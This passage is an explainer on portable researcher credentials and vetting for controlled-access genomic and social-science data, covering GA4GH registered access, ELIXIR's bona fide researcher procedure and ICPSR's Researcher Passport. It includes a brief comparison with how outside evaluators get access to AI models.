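# Portable researcher credentials for controlled data and AI model evaluation

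## Vetting, access tiers and portable credentials

A portable researcher credential is a record that one institution has vetted a researcher, which other institutions can verify and rely on. Vetting means checking a person, their organisation and their project before granting access to something restricted, such as patients' genome sequences. Archives of genomic and social-science data have been building such credentials since the 2010s. People who test AI models from outside the companies that make them could also use similar credentials.

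Suppose a university geneticist wants to study depression and needs data held in three places. Some of the genome sequences are in the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and others are in the German Human Genome-Phenome Archive (GHGA). The survey data are at ICPSR, a social-science archive at the University of Michigan.

For the first, NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* requires her to be a permanent employee of her university, at roughly the level of a professor or senior researcher. She also needs an account in NIH's grants system and an official at her university who will co-sign the request. GHGA's *Accessing Data* advises applicants to use an institutional email address and to state their institute and position, so that reviewers can confirm where they work and judge their standing to do the research. ICPSR asks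 for her name, contact details, affiliation and the signature of a legal representative of her university, and in most cases she must have a PhD, JD or MD. The forms differ, but she spends a good part of each showing who she is, where she works and that she is a genuine researcher.

*Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards* (Cabili, Carey et al., 2018) described this duplication in genomics. Each committee separately verified an applicant's identity, credentials and affiliation, and committees had no way to build on each other's work.

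*Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 35 members of data access committees. Of these, 34% named checking the researcher's identity and standing as a common cause of delay, and 23% named checking that the institution was legitimate. Incomplete application forms were named by 71%, but a credential would fix these only where the missing items are facts about the person. About 27% of committees took at least a month over a request, and Lawson and colleagues estimate that a researcher who applies to four committees will probably wait a month or more. That is plausible, because if each committee independently has a 27% chance of taking that long, the chance that at least one does is about 72%. The percentages are rough, since the sample is small and some of it came from a volunteer group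 working on committee standards.

### Open, registered and controlled access

Much research data requires no vetting. The usual way of sorting data by how much vetting it requires comes from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), a non-profit that began in 2013 and has more than 500 member organisations. It writes technical and policy standards for sharing genomic and health data, including the GA4GH Passport, a standard bundle of signed statements about one user.

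Voisin, Linden and colleagues (2021), in *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions*, set out three tiers:

- **Open access.** Anyone can use the data, commonly without giving a name, subject at most to a licence.
- **Registered access.** Anyone whom the data provider can confirm as a researcher may use the data after accepting standard terms. Nobody reviews the project.
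- **Controlled access.** A researcher applies for a particular dataset, and a committee reviews both the applicant and the proposed use.

The middle tier is the newest. Dyke, Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Registered access*, proposed it for data that carries some risk to the people it describes, but too little to justify reviewing every project. One of their examples is the Wellcome Trust Case-Control Consortium, a British genetics project that published summary figures on how common gene variants were. The consortium began to require registration after it emerged that someone might be able to re-identify participants from those figures. Dyke and colleagues considered several grades of registration but settled on a single minimum standard so that registration systems around the world could recognise each other's users.

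The access tier determines how much a credential can do. Under registered access, the decision depends almost entirely on facts about the applicant. If she accepts the terms, a trustworthy statement that she is a bona fide researcher (one whom a stated procedure has confirmed as genuine and in good standing) is nearly enough to decide the request. Under controlled access, the same statement settles only one part of a longer review. All three of the geneticist's datasets are under controlled access, which ICPSR calls "restricted-use".

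### What a data access committee does

A data access committee usually reviews controlled-access requests, deciding who may use a dataset and for what purpose. The committee is often separate from the archive that stores the data. At the European Genome-phenome Archive (EGA), one of the largest stores of human genomic data, requests go to whoever controls the dataset, according to EGA's *What is a DAC?* Each EGA dataset has one committee, but a single committee may oversee hundreds of datasets. In 2021, Voisin and colleagues reported that EGA could pass on permissions from 1,349 committees. NIH, by contrast, runs its own committees for dbGaP.

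The geneticist's dbGaP request would go through these steps, according to NIH:

1. She submits a request that includes a statement of what she will do with the data.
2. The system sends it to her university's signing official, who approves and co-signs it or sends it back.
3. The committee for that dataset compares the request with NIH policy, with any rules of the funding programme, and with the limits on how researchers may use the data.
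4. The committee approves the request, rejects it with a reason, or returns it for revision.
5. If it approves, she has access for one year. Before the year ends she must apply to renew or file a report closing the project.

The accompanying agreement binds the investigator, her institution and NIH. This makes her institution answerable for what she does with the data, which is one reason committees care so much about where an applicant works.

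NIH lists the most common reasons for rejection. One is an ethics approval letter that does not meet the dataset's requirements, and another is a research statement that does not fit the limits on the data. The rest are personnel errors, such as naming collaborators from a different institution or listing oneself as the signing official. A portable credential could catch some of the personnel errors, but it would not help a project that the data's terms rule out.

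Checks on the applicant are often simple. EGA's *Best Practices* suggests that a committee look for an institutional email address, search PubMed or LinkedIn for signs that the applicant is suitably qualified, and confirm that the applicant's organisation exists and still employs them. Two committees that run these checks on the same person in the same week should get the same results.

Committees may still reach different verdicts because they work in very different ways. In the survey by Lawson and colleagues, 37% of committees had the full membership review each request and 11% left it to one person; 41% required a unanimous decision and another 41% a majority. *From the principles of genomic data sharing* (Shabani, Knoppers and Borry, 2015) looked at 212 committees listed at EGA and found that only a few were adequately described on the EGA website. Procedures for deciding who counted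 as a qualified researcher were often poorly defined. GA4GH has since published procedural standards for committees, but only as guidance. A committee has little reason to accept another committee's decision if it cannot see how that decision was reached.

### Four questions inside one decision

An approval combines answers to at least four questions, and the answers come from different people.

| Question | Typical evidence | Who is best placed to answer | Could the answer travel? |
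|---|---|---|---|
| Who is this person? | Verified login, institutional email address | Home institution or an identity service | Yes |
| Is she a qualified researcher? | Post, degree, publications | Home institution | Mostly, while she stays in the post |
| Does this dataset permit this project? | Research statement, ethics approval | The dataset's own committee | Seldom |
| Is her place of work secure? | Security plan or self-assessment | Whoever runs the computers | For the same computers only |

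*The Five Safes*, a framework that data services already use to decide on access to sensitive data, makes a similar division between safe people, projects, settings, data and outputs. The last two concern the dataset and the published results, so an applicant's credential matters little to them. Splitting "safe people" into identity and qualification is useful because an organization that can confirm a person's identity may know nothing about their research.

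Identity is the easiest part of a credential to reuse, since it does not change from one dataset to the next. Qualification is harder to reuse because archives set different rules. Under NIH rules, a postdoctoral fellow cannot submit a request to dbGaP, though she may work on a project that an eligible senior colleague oversees. The same postdoc, with a PhD and a university affiliation, would usually meet ICPSR's requirements for a lead investigator. A credential that recorded only that she was "qualified" would therefore mislead one of the two archives, but each could apply its own rule if the credential recorded her degree, post, employer and the date of the check.

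Whether a project is permissible depends on what the people in the dataset agreed to. Cabili and colleagues give the example of data available only for non-commercial research related to cancer. Our geneticist's depression study would not qualify for that data, however good her credentials were and even if another committee had approved it. Another committee's approval can count where data holders have agreed to this in advance. Voisin and colleagues describe the Autism Sharing Initiative, a network of institutions with autism datasets, whose members can choose to admit researchers approved by another member's committee. Each member still sets its own policy.

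Security assessments apply to a computer system more than to a person. NIH requires investigators to attest that their institution has assessed its system against NIST SP 800-171, a US government list of security controls, and that the controls are in place or there is a plan for them. The attestation covers only the systems that store the genomic data, according to the University of Kentucky's *QA from NIH Security Best Practices for Users of Genomic Controlled Access* (2025). A second archive could perhaps accept it for data on the same system, but it would not cover the machines at the geneticist's next university. For some datasets, ICPSR avoids most of the problem by keeping the data on its own servers. Researchers work through a remote desktop, cannot move files out themselves, and need not choose a security plan.

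### Issuers, holders and relying institutions

Passing any of these answers along involves three roles. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026) defines them as an issuer, who creates a credential, a holder, who possesses and presents it, and a verifier, who checks it. The geneticist's university could issue a signed statement that she is on its faculty, and she would hold it and present it to dbGaP, GHGA and ICPSR, which would each check it. "Relying institution" is a better name for the third role here, because after the easy step of checking the signature, the institution has to decide whether to act on somebody else's statement.

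A valid signature shows who issued a statement and that nobody has altered it since. As W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) makes explicit, it does not show that the statement is true, so the verifier must still apply its own rules to the issuer and the claims. A sham university, for example, could validly sign a statement that someone is a professor. Institutions that want to rely on each other therefore also need a trust framework, meaning agreed rules about whose statements to accept. Voisin and colleagues acknowledge that the GA4GH Passport and its companion login standard do not provide one.

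This kind of reliance differs from a shared login, which is far more common. When a website uses "sign in with Google", Google confirms that the visitor controls a certain account, and the website decides what she may do. NIST's *Common Federation Requirements*, part of the US standards agency's digital identity guidelines, covers how one organisation can log a user in to another's service but leaves access decisions out of scope.

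At GHGA, the geneticist needs a Life Science Login, an account that works across many research services, before she can file a request. The dataset's committee still makes its own decision, and it also confirms her identity independently of GHGA, through a separately verified address that she shares with the committee.

A login can include an institution's confirmation of a researcher's status. ELIXIR, a European research infrastructure that unites life-science organisations to manage biological data, launched a common login in late 2016. By the end of 2017, 36 services relied on it, according to *Common ELIXIR Service for Researcher Authentication and Authorisation* (Linden, Prochazka and colleagues, 2018). When a researcher signs in through her university, the university can also confirm that she is on its faculty, and services that use this information trust the university to be accurate.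 She has to refresh the information every 12 months.

ICPSR, the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research, was founded in 1962 and holds public and restricted social-science data. In 2018 it proposed a Researcher Passport, separate from the GA4GH Passport, that would let archives share the results of checks on trusted researchers. The plan drew on a study of 23 repositories' policies, according to the Institute for Social Research's *Report details progress on new researcher credentialing system* (2018). Researcher Passport is now the name of ICPSR's registration and login system, and ICPSR's *What is Researcher Passport?* lists Google, LinkedIn and ORCID accounts as other ways to log in. None of these accounts shows that its owner is a qualified researcher, and people who want restricted data must still supply their affiliation, research plan and signed agreement.

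UK LLC, a British service that gives researchers secure access to data from long-running health studies, relies on another body's decision about each researcher. All users must already be accredited by the Office for National Statistics, the UK's statistics agency. UK LLC's *The Five Safes* also requires a signed user agreement, a job at a non-commercial UK institution, and ethical approval for the project.

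### The same problem in AI evaluation

Third-party evaluators, the people and organisations outside an AI developer that test its models, are now in much the same position as the geneticist. Developers and government AI safety institutes run their own access programmes, and each checks an evaluator separately. The four questions apply here with small changes: a developer needs to know who the evaluator is, whether she is competent to run the tests, whether the developer itself is willing to allow those tests on that model, and whether she will keep what she learns secure. A shared credential could spare her some of the repetition if developers and institutes were willing to accept someone else's answers to the first two questions, and perhaps the last. Each developer would still have to decide which tests to allow.

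## Deciding which checks can be done once

How much repeated vetting a credential could remove depends on what data repositories ask applicants and how many of the answers would be the same at the next repository. The most detailed evidence comes from a study of 23 repositories with restricted data, 16 in the United States and 7 in other countries, by the ICPSR team that designed the Researcher Passport. *Researcher Credentialing for Administrative Data* (Tyler, Davidson Bleckman and Levenstein, 2018) drew on 355 documents, such as application forms and data use agreements, and 13 interviews. *Facilitating Access to Restricted Data* (Tyler, 2020) describes the same study more fully but lists nine interviews. The discrepancy has little effect on the figures below, which cover only requirements that a repository had stated explicitly.

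| Requirement | Repositories (of 23) |
|---|---|
| Name | 18 |
| Institutional affiliation | 18 |
| Statement of purpose | 15 |
| Role at the institution | 14 |
| Contact information | 13 |
| Signed data use agreement | 13 |
| Country of residence | 10 |
| Data security plan | 8 |
| Supervisor's details | 7 |
| Ethics review | 6 |
| Project timeline | 5 |
| Justification for needing the data | 5 |
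| Training in privacy and confidentiality | 4 |
| CV | 3 |

The other five repositories do not necessarily admit anonymous applicants, since staff may check things that the forms never mention.

Identity requirements were the most uniform. Staff told Tyler that they look the applicant up on the institution's website and check whether the name, email address and post match. Someone who claims to work at the University of Michigan but gives a Gmail address and can't be found on the university's site does not get the data. Incomplete or inaccurate details at this stage often delayed approval.

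Nearly all the interviewees thought that researchers should learn how to handle restricted data, but only six of the 23 repositories required any extra training, and their requirements had little in common. Most repositories do not check training now, so a credential that recorded it would save them no work. It might still make them more willing to trust a researcher they do not know.

### Incompatible names for sensitive data

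The team also found that repositories had no common terms for how sensitive their data were. Most called the least sensitive data "public-use", but others used "green", "unrestricted" or "Category 0". "Restricted" was the most common term for highly sensitive data and one of the two most common for moderately sensitive data. Some labels described the data ("confidential"), while others described how people access them ("virtual enclave", a remote desktop like ICPSR's).

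According to Tyler and colleagues, this inconsistency leads repositories to reject identity checks made by other institutions. Although the labels describe data, a repository usually checks people more thoroughly when the data are more sensitive. If one archive tells another that it has cleared our geneticist for "restricted" data, the second archive cannot tell whether she passed a check meant for moderate risk or for high risk, so the safe course is to check her again.

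That explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it or report how many repositories refused outside checks. Vocabulary may not be the main obstacle. *Privacy Impact Assessments for Digital Repositories* (Mhaidli, Cundiff and colleagues, 2022) examined the Researcher Passport for privacy risks and noted that complicated access procedures also let institutions hoard data under the guise of protecting confidentiality. A common glossary would not persuade an archive to share data it wanted to keep to itself.

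In *Identifying restricted data repositories supporting mediated access via data usage agreements*, Oberlies and Potterbusch (2026) found 16 American social-science repositories that accept sensitive data and review requests for it. The repositories still lacked a shared vocabulary, so Oberlies and Potterbusch had to write their own glossary.

The ICPSR team proposed four levels to replace the competing labels:

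- **Low:** the data contain no identifiable information and are generally public.
- **Moderate:** the data are not fully anonymised, and the risk is more than trivial.
- **High:** the data are not anonymised, but they contain no direct identifiers, such as names.
- **Highest:** the data include direct identifiers and need special handling.

A researcher's passport would state the highest level at which she qualified for a streamlined review. If she asked for more sensitive data, the repository would review her more closely. Besides the passport, she would need permission from the data's custodian for particular datasets, one project and a fixed period. Levenstein, Tyler and Davidson Bleckman called this permission a visa in *The Researcher Passport*, but it is unrelated to the GA4GH visa.

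The weak point is the line between moderate and high. Survey data without names can still reveal who took part. Pienta, Jang and Levenstein (2023) explain in *Beyond Legal Frameworks and Security Controls for Accessing Confidential Survey Data* that the risk rises when a survey follows the same people for years, interviews several members of a household, or records detailed locations. Two archives could easily put such a survey at different levels. Unless they agreed on how to classify data as well as what to call the levels, the geneticist's "moderate" clearance would be as ambiguous as her "restricted" one.

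### How long each check stays good

The Researcher Passport plan separates facts about a person from permission for a project, which is useful for sorting the requirements. This division leaves out the applicant's organisation, which repositories also check. It also helps to ask, for each requirement, what could make an earlier answer wrong.

| Subject | Certify once | Refresh | Check for each request |
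|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Identity, degrees | Affiliation, role, contact details, supervisor, country of residence, general training, record of data use | Whether she meets this archive's eligibility rules |
| Organisation | Little beyond its legal identity | Who may sign for it, security of its computers | Signature on this agreement |
| Project | Nothing | Ethics approval, if the project changes or the approval expires | Purpose, need for the data, timeline, security plan, fit with the data's terms |

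A PhD needs to be verified only once, but most other facts about a researcher go out of date. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives full accreditation for five years to people who pass a test on handling data safely and have either a suitable degree or at least three years of quantitative research experience. To renew, they must have their qualifications or experience checked again and pass the test again.

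ONS also offers three-year provisional accreditation to people who do not yet qualify for full accreditation. A fully accredited colleague at the same organisation must supervise them and take responsibility for their work. If either person changes jobs after six months, the accreditation loses its basis two and a half years before it expires. Records of affiliation and supervision therefore need an update whenever either changes, as well as a periodic check. Repositories often depend on the researcher for that update, and Pienta and colleagues list failing to report a change of affiliation among the common ways in which people break their data agreements.

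Only some training carries over from one archive to another. A course on research ethics or confidentiality is useful anywhere. But ICPSR also requires users of its virtual enclave to take recurring training in that system's rules, such as getting all output reviewed and not copying results into a notebook. An archive with a different system would have to teach its own rules.

A researcher's record with restricted data may be the most valuable item to share. In Tyler's account, a repository judges first-time applicants mainly on their signed promises, experience and training, but gives more weight to past behavior when judging returning users. The repositories hold that record, not the university, so a researcher with ten blameless years at one archive is a first-time applicant at the next. Levenstein and colleagues wanted visas to build up into a history, like stamps in a passport. Such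 a history can get worse, unlike a degree, so repositories would need an up-to-date copy.

Some checks on organisations need not be repeated for every employee. Before anyone can use ONS's secure data service from an office or from home, their organisation must have a connectivity agreement with ONS, and the dataset's rules must allow such access. A record of who may sign for an institution would also help. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (Simpson, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2010 survey of genetic epidemiologists, including 80 who had obtained data from dbGaP. Most said it was easy to find the right signatory, but 18% disagreed. Signatories ranged from research administrators to university presidents.

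Project requirements are the least portable, although some stay the same from one application to the next. The geneticist is running one depression study, so she can send the same ethics approval to all three archives. Each archive must still check it against the terms of its own data. The word "approved" can also cover very different reviews. Among the dbGaP users in the survey, 16% had gone through a full ethics board review and 38% through an expedited one. Another 20% had a waiver or an exemption, and 15% worked at institutions that required no approval for dbGaP data.

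Repositories also check whether their data suit the project, which no other archive can do for them. One staff member told Tyler that reviewers judge only whether the data could help to answer the research question, not whether the question is a good one.

A credential based on the most common requirements would have the same gaps as those requirements. Repositories often treat a degree and a university post as evidence of experience, but none of the 23 repositories explicitly said how a commercial researcher without them could show the same competence.

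### How much work sharing could save

An example with invented figures shows how the saving works. Suppose that six gatekeepers, meaning institutions that each control access to some data, vet the same researcher. Each spends 10 hours on checks of the person and 30 hours on checks of the project. If they work separately, the total is

6 × (10 + 30) = 240 hours.

Now suppose that an issuer makes the personal checks once, and that each gatekeeper needs half an hour to verify the resulting credential. The total becomes

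10 + 6 × (30 + 0.5) = 193 hours.

Sharing saves 47 hours, or about 20%. More gatekeepers would raise that percentage, but not by much. Let *n* be the number of gatekeepers, *p* the hours of personal checks, *q* the hours of project checks and *v* the hours needed to verify a credential. The share of the work saved is

[(*n* − 1)*p* − *nv*] / [*n*(*p* + *q*)].

As *n* grows, the saving approaches (*p* − *v*) / (*p* + *q*), which is just under 24% here. Better software can reduce *v*, but even if verification took no time, the saving could not exceed *p* / (*p* + *q*), the personal share of the work, which is 25%.

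Changing the assumptions one at a time, still with six gatekeepers, gives very different results:

| Assumption | Separate vetting | Shared vetting | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours personal, 30 hours project | 240 hours | 193 hours | 20% |
| 30 hours personal, 10 hours project | 240 hours | 93 hours | 61% |
| 10 hours personal, no project review | 60 hours | 13 hours | 78% |
| As in the first row, but each gatekeeper repeats half the personal checks | 240 hours | 223 hours | 7% |

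The third row resembles registered access. Sharing saves 47 hours, as in the first row, but here those hours are most of the work. In the last row, the gatekeepers accept the credential but do not fully trust it, so nearly two-thirds of the original saving disappears.

In the first case, each gatekeeper saves nine and a half hours, while the issuer spends ten hours and saves nothing unless it is also a gatekeeper. The calculations leave out the work of setting up the issuer, renewing credentials and handling complaints.

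The actual checks on a person may well take up less than a quarter of the work, since looking someone up on a university website takes less than ten hours. Tyler found that the same member of staff usually reviews both the person and the project, so a credential would shorten that review but not eliminate it.

### Where the waiting comes from

Researchers care more about when they will get the data than about staff hours, and saving staff hours does not always get them the data sooner. If a repository checks the person while it reviews the project, the researcher has to wait for the slower of the two, so removing the faster one saves staff time without shortening the wait.

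According to ONS, the median project application between October 2025 and September 2026 took 50 working days, or about ten weeks, from submission to approval. Getting the data to the researcher then took a median of 17 more working days. The approval stage includes feasibility and ethics checks and approval by the data's owners, which alone can take several weeks or longer. Researcher accreditation is a separate process that can run at the same time, and ONS gives no comparable figure for it. If accreditation usually takes less than ten weeks, an applicant who is already accredited will get a project decision no sooner than one who applies for both together.

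The mean time to approval was 56 working days, or 35 excluding the time applications spent with the researchers themselves. Applicants therefore accounted for 21 days, more than a third of the total.

The UK Data Service's *Application turnaround times* page gives a rougher estimate of about three to four months to get access, if the application is well prepared and needs no changes. Most of the stages it describes concern the project, including review by the data owners. Researchers who have finished their safe-researcher training by the time of the decision are likely to get access immediately, so here too they can meet the personal requirements while the project is being reviewed.

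*Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) describes a childhood cancer project's experience collecting data from many sources at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Straightforward applications took two to three months on average, and complicated ones took up to six. Much of the trouble it describes came from contracts, which needed several rounds of internal review, including one by the university's lawyers. One Canadian request took more than six months and required approval from the Canadian Finance Ministry. A credential for the scientists would not have removed the need for these contract reviews or the ministry's approval.

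The survey by Simpson and colleagues is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether checking the person caused much of the delay. If it did, people whom NIH already knew might expect to get their data faster. Thirty respondents had applied to dbGaP more than once, and the times they reported for their latest application did not differ noticeably from those for first applications. This is weak evidence because the group was small, the answers relied on memory, and the survey is now 16 years old. The result could also mean either that the personal checks were always quick or that NIH repeated them in full.

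The survey of data access committees by Lawson and colleagues found that personal checks hold up some requests. But 29% of respondents also named disagreements within the committee over what the data's terms allowed, and 63% said they often or always went back to the original consent forms. The survey covered the causes of delay but did not measure how many days each one added.

None of these sources separates the time spent on personal checks from that spent on project checks. Most of the delays they describe in detail come from projects, contracts and data owners, which suggests that a credential would shorten the typical wait for controlled data only modestly. A repository could test this by recording when each kind of check starts and ends, and which kind was still unfinished the day before it made its decision.

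## Certifying that someone is a researcher

Under registered access, where nobody reviews the project, the decision to grant access depends mostly on whether the applicant is a researcher. It is hard to decide who should confirm this and how much to trust their confirmation.

### The registered access model

When Dyke and colleagues proposed a common form of registered access in 2018, several genomics projects already had their own versions. Bravo, a catalogue of genetic variants, asked for a Google login tied to a work email address and online agreement to its conditions. PhenomeCentral, which helps clinicians find other patients with ultra-rare disorders, checked institutional email addresses, publications and university websites. The proposal set out one process for all such projects, in three stages:

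- **Authentication.** The user proves her identity and gives her position, affiliation and institutional contact details. Somebody else confirms her role.
- **Attestation.** She agrees to a standard set of statements about who she is and how she will use the data.
- **Authorisation.** The service checks the results against its own policy and grants access.

The model has two categories of user. A person counts as a bona fide researcher if her home institution confirms it or a researcher confirmed by an institution vouches for her. A clinical care professional needs either the institution's confirmation or a professional licence, such as a General Medical Council number in the UK. Anyone who fits neither category can ask a data access committee to assess them individually.

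A medical licence usually brings professional oversight and the possibility of discipline. Researchers have no equivalent register, so the model relies on their employers. Dyke and colleagues considered using publications as evidence but worried that they are weak evidence of whether someone is still active, and that "predatory" journals will print almost anything. Linden and colleagues report that ELIXIR's first version nevertheless accepted a single publication in a European archive as proof that someone was a researcher. ELIXIR's later descriptions of its procedure omit this option.

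The attestation has seven parts. The user states that she:

1. works in biological or health research, or as a clinician in genetic or genomic medicine, and will use the data only for that work;
2. will follow GA4GH's framework for responsible data sharing;
3. will obey the ethical and legal rules of her institution and country;
4. will not try to identify anyone in the data without written permission from the data provider's institution;
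5. will keep the data confidential and share it only with authorised people;
6. will protect the data and delete it when she no longer needs it or her permission runs out;
7. will use the data only as the provider allows, including any limits written as Consent Codes, which are standard labels for what participants agreed to.

Only the geneticist signs these promises. Her university, which would have to co-sign a dbGaP request, makes no commitment here. Dyke and colleagues expect that after a breach the data holder would contact the university, which would discipline her as it would for plagiarism. That may well happen, but the data holder would be relying on the university's goodwill.

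Three GA4GH projects worked out how the model could apply to real data. The Beacon Project lets people search datasets around the world for a genetic variant. An open search shows only whether the variant is present, while a registered user might also learn that the people who carry it have a particular disease. Matchmaker Exchange links databases of patients with rare diseases. It connected two investigators only if both had searched with a similar patient, and registration would let one of them search alone and see details of a match. The BRCA Challenge, which gathers evidence on variants in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes, hoped to show registered users patient data that it could not release openly.

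The pilots mainly tested whether projects could agree on definitions and build them into software. Dyke and colleagues give no figures on how much time registration saved or how often registered users broke the terms.

### ELIXIR's procedure

Linden, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *A report on how the GA4GH researcher ID specifications have been implemented*, describe how ELIXIR put the model into practice. If the geneticist's university supports it, she goes through these steps:

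1. She picks her university on the ELIXIR login page and signs in with her usual university account. The connection runs through eduGAIN, a service that links national networks of university logins.
2. The university sends ELIXIR a standard label for her relationship with it, such as "faculty", "student" or "member".
3. If the label is "faculty", ELIXIR records her as a bona fide researcher. No one reviews anything by hand.
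4. ELIXIR invites her to join a special group, and the application form contains the attestation. She becomes a member as soon as she submits it.
5. ELIXIR can now issue the two GA4GH visas that registered services look for, one for her status and one for the terms she accepted.

Some universities do not offer this kind of login or do not pass on the label, and data protection law makes some reluctant to send staff details to other countries. ELIXIR had two manual routes for these cases in 2021. In one, it could give a university's signing official control of a group called "faculty at" that university, and everyone the official invited received researcher status for 12 months.

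The other manual route was vouching. The applicant filled in a form naming a colleague, who approved or refused the request. The colleague's status had to come from an institution, so someone who had been vouched for could not vouch for anyone else.

At least one of the three routes has probably stopped working. ELIXIR's login has since become part of Life Science Login, a move that EOSC Future's *LS LOGIN and EOSC AAI* (2023), a presentation from a European open-science project, describes as complete. ELIXIR's *Bona fide researcher service* page, which refers to the new login, lists only two routes, a university login and vouching, and marks the vouching form "coming soon". It does not mention signing officials. Vouching seems to have worked in 2021 and then been lost in the move, so a researcher applying now can count only on the university login.

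Students and trainees, for whom Dyke and colleagues mainly intended vouching, lose most from this. A university will usually label a doctoral student "student", which does not qualify. She can log in with an ORCID or Google account, according to AIDA Data Hub's *Life Science federation login*, but that will not give her researcher status.

### What a university login shows

The label that reaches ELIXIR looks like an email address, for example faculty@cam.ac.uk. The part before the @ sign describes the person's role, and the part after it, called the scope, identifies the institution.

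Without checks on the scope, one institution's login server could issue labels in another's name. National login networks must check that a university is entitled to a scope before registering it, and each service should compare the scope on every incoming label with the register. *Proposals for additional scope checking in eduGAIN* (Stuart, 2026) warns that if a service skips this comparison, a rogue login server can claim any scope. eduGAIN cannot tell whether services make the comparison.

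Stuart, who works at Jisc, a UK technology body for universities, proposes checks that eduGAIN could make itself. It could look for scopes that appear in two countries' registers, reject badly formed scopes, and restrict entries that use a pattern to cover many scopes at once. The known problems are small. Eight login servers use patterns, one scope has a stray @ sign, and Stuart expects most duplicates to be mistakes. Still, a service that gives access to sensitive data should confirm that its own software checks scopes.

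The role is harder to interpret. Cormack and Linden (2015), in *REFEDs ePSA usage comparison v0.13*, compared how different countries' networks used the standard labels. "Faculty" fairly consistently meant people whose main job was teaching or research, but the meanings of "staff" and "employee" varied. In the UK "staff" includes academics, but in most other networks it excludes them. Swiss universities did not use "employee" at all, so a Finnish service that relied on that label to admit every university employee could have excluded all those in Switzerland.

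ELIXIR's choice of "faculty" was therefore sensible, but the label still does not mean "researcher". AAF's *eduPersonScopedAffiliation*, from Australia's university login network, defines it as academic or research staff. The UK federation's *Attribute Usage* describes it as an American term for teaching staff and recommends "staff" for everyone. GA4GH warns in its own specification that "faculty" could mean someone who does research, teaches, or works with students.

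As a result, a lecturer who has never done research may qualify automatically, while a full-time research fellow whose UK university labels her only "staff" does not. Emeritus professors and unpaid visiting lecturers may or may not qualify. Internet2, a US university technology consortium, sees no practical way to make existing use of these labels consistent.

The UK federation suggests that a service that needs a precise category write its own definition and ask universities to mark the people who meet it. "Researcher under the GA4GH definition" could be one such category. It would be more accurate than "faculty", but it would work only at universities that agreed to mark people.

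Even an accurate "faculty" label describes only a person's job. A professor of medieval history is as much "faculty" as a geneticist is, and ELIXIR's procedure would stop him only at the first line of the attestation, where he would have to claim to work in health research. The label also does not show whether someone knows how to handle sensitive data. A professor who misused data last year will probably still be "faculty" unless the university has dismissed him.

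Dyke and colleagues argue that institutions are trustworthy sources because they know their own researchers and are vetted by funders. That is a good reason to believe a university about whom it employs, but a weaker reason to believe that the person will treat the data properly, which the university has not been asked to judge.

Dyke and colleagues found that deciding which institutions to believe was more controversial than checking individuals, because people who want genetic data work for private clinics, charities and companies as well as universities. They saw a need for a comparable system for researchers in industry.

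### Who should make the claim

GA4GH's specification has labels for the source of a claim, so a service can accept some sources and refuse others. Four of these sources matter for researcher status, and they differ in the information they have and in what they could lose if a claim is false.

| Source | What backs the claim | How it can fail | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher herself | Her word, and the risk of losing access | She lies, or someone uses her identity | Promises about her own conduct |
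| Another researcher | Personal knowledge and reputation | He vouches as a favour, or does not notice when she leaves | Students, trainees and visitors |
| The university's database | Records the university keeps for its own use | The categories are too broad, or the record is out of date | Large numbers of ordinary employees |
| A signing official | Formal authority to commit the university | The official does not know her, or is slow to report changes | People whom the database mislabels |

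A university database is the best default. It costs almost nothing per person, and the university has its own reasons to keep it accurate. But ELIXIR receives the record only when the researcher signs in through her university. If she leaves her post and then signs in with an ORCID account, ELIXIR may keep treating her as faculty until the 12 months run out.

A signing official can use judgement to confirm that someone does research when a database doesn't show it, as with a research fellow labelled "staff". The official also speaks for the university, so a data holder has someone to complain to. But an official at a large university may never have met the applicant and may look her up in the same database.

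A supervisor who vouches for a student knows what she works on and whether she is careful, which a personnel record won't show. But the student may register without an institution's backing, and Dyke and colleagues note that the person who vouched for her could be held liable if she misuses the data. That risk might make people careful about whom they vouch for, or discourage them from vouching at all.

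Some communities have made vouching stricter. Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a computer operating system, requires an existing member to sign each new member's encryption key. The two usually meet in person and show government identity documents. This gives strong evidence of identity but not of programming skill, and Debian also requires another member to vouch for each newcomer. Members who break the rules lose their access.

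Databrary's *Requesting access* describes how an institution authorises an investigator to use its library of restricted research data, and the investigator then authorises affiliates. This lets students get access while keeping a named investigator responsible for each of them. Dyke and colleagues wanted something similar for registered access, with every registered user able to see who had vouched for whom.

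Self-declaration is useless as proof of employment but hard to replace when a researcher must make a promise. Only the geneticist can promise that she will not try to identify participants, although her university could promise to act if she did. ELIXIR therefore relies on the university to confirm her role and asks her to agree to the terms herself. The weak point is her field of research, which she declares herself even though a colleague or official could easily confirm it.

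### What researcher status opens

ELIXIR's main example of a registered service is its Beacon Network. Suppose the geneticist wants to know which European datasets contain a variant she suspects is linked to depression. She signs in and enters the variant, and the network passes her question to many separate databases, called beacons. Before giving a detailed answer, each beacon checks with ELIXIR that she is a researcher and has accepted the terms.

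An anonymous user would learn only whether the dataset contains the variant. A registered user may also learn how common it is, which could reveal something about the people who gave samples. In a webinar summarised by GA4GH, Linden presented this as a lightweight way to check whether a dataset is worth applying for. It could save a researcher weeks of waiting for data that turn out not to contain the variant.

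The range of such services is small. In August 2021 only six of ELIXIR's production services requested GA4GH Passports, and some of those six used them for controlled data. Voisin and colleagues describe registered access mainly as a way to search for datasets and see detailed summaries.

Researcher status would not be enough to get a geneticist genome sequences that are under controlled access. A committee decides whether her project fits the limits on that data, whereas under registered access she decides this herself and promises to respect the limits. The committee's decision is still needed even with better proof that she is a researcher, because an honest and well-qualified geneticist can misread a consent form.

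Some datasets under controlled access may not need a committee. Dyke and colleagues limited their model to data whose consent agreements and ethics approvals allow registered access, but they expected that it might replace many controlled-access arrangements once there was evidence that it could hold users accountable. A data holder considering that change would want to know how often registered users break their promises and how often they are caught.

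## Encoding and checking a GA4GH Passport

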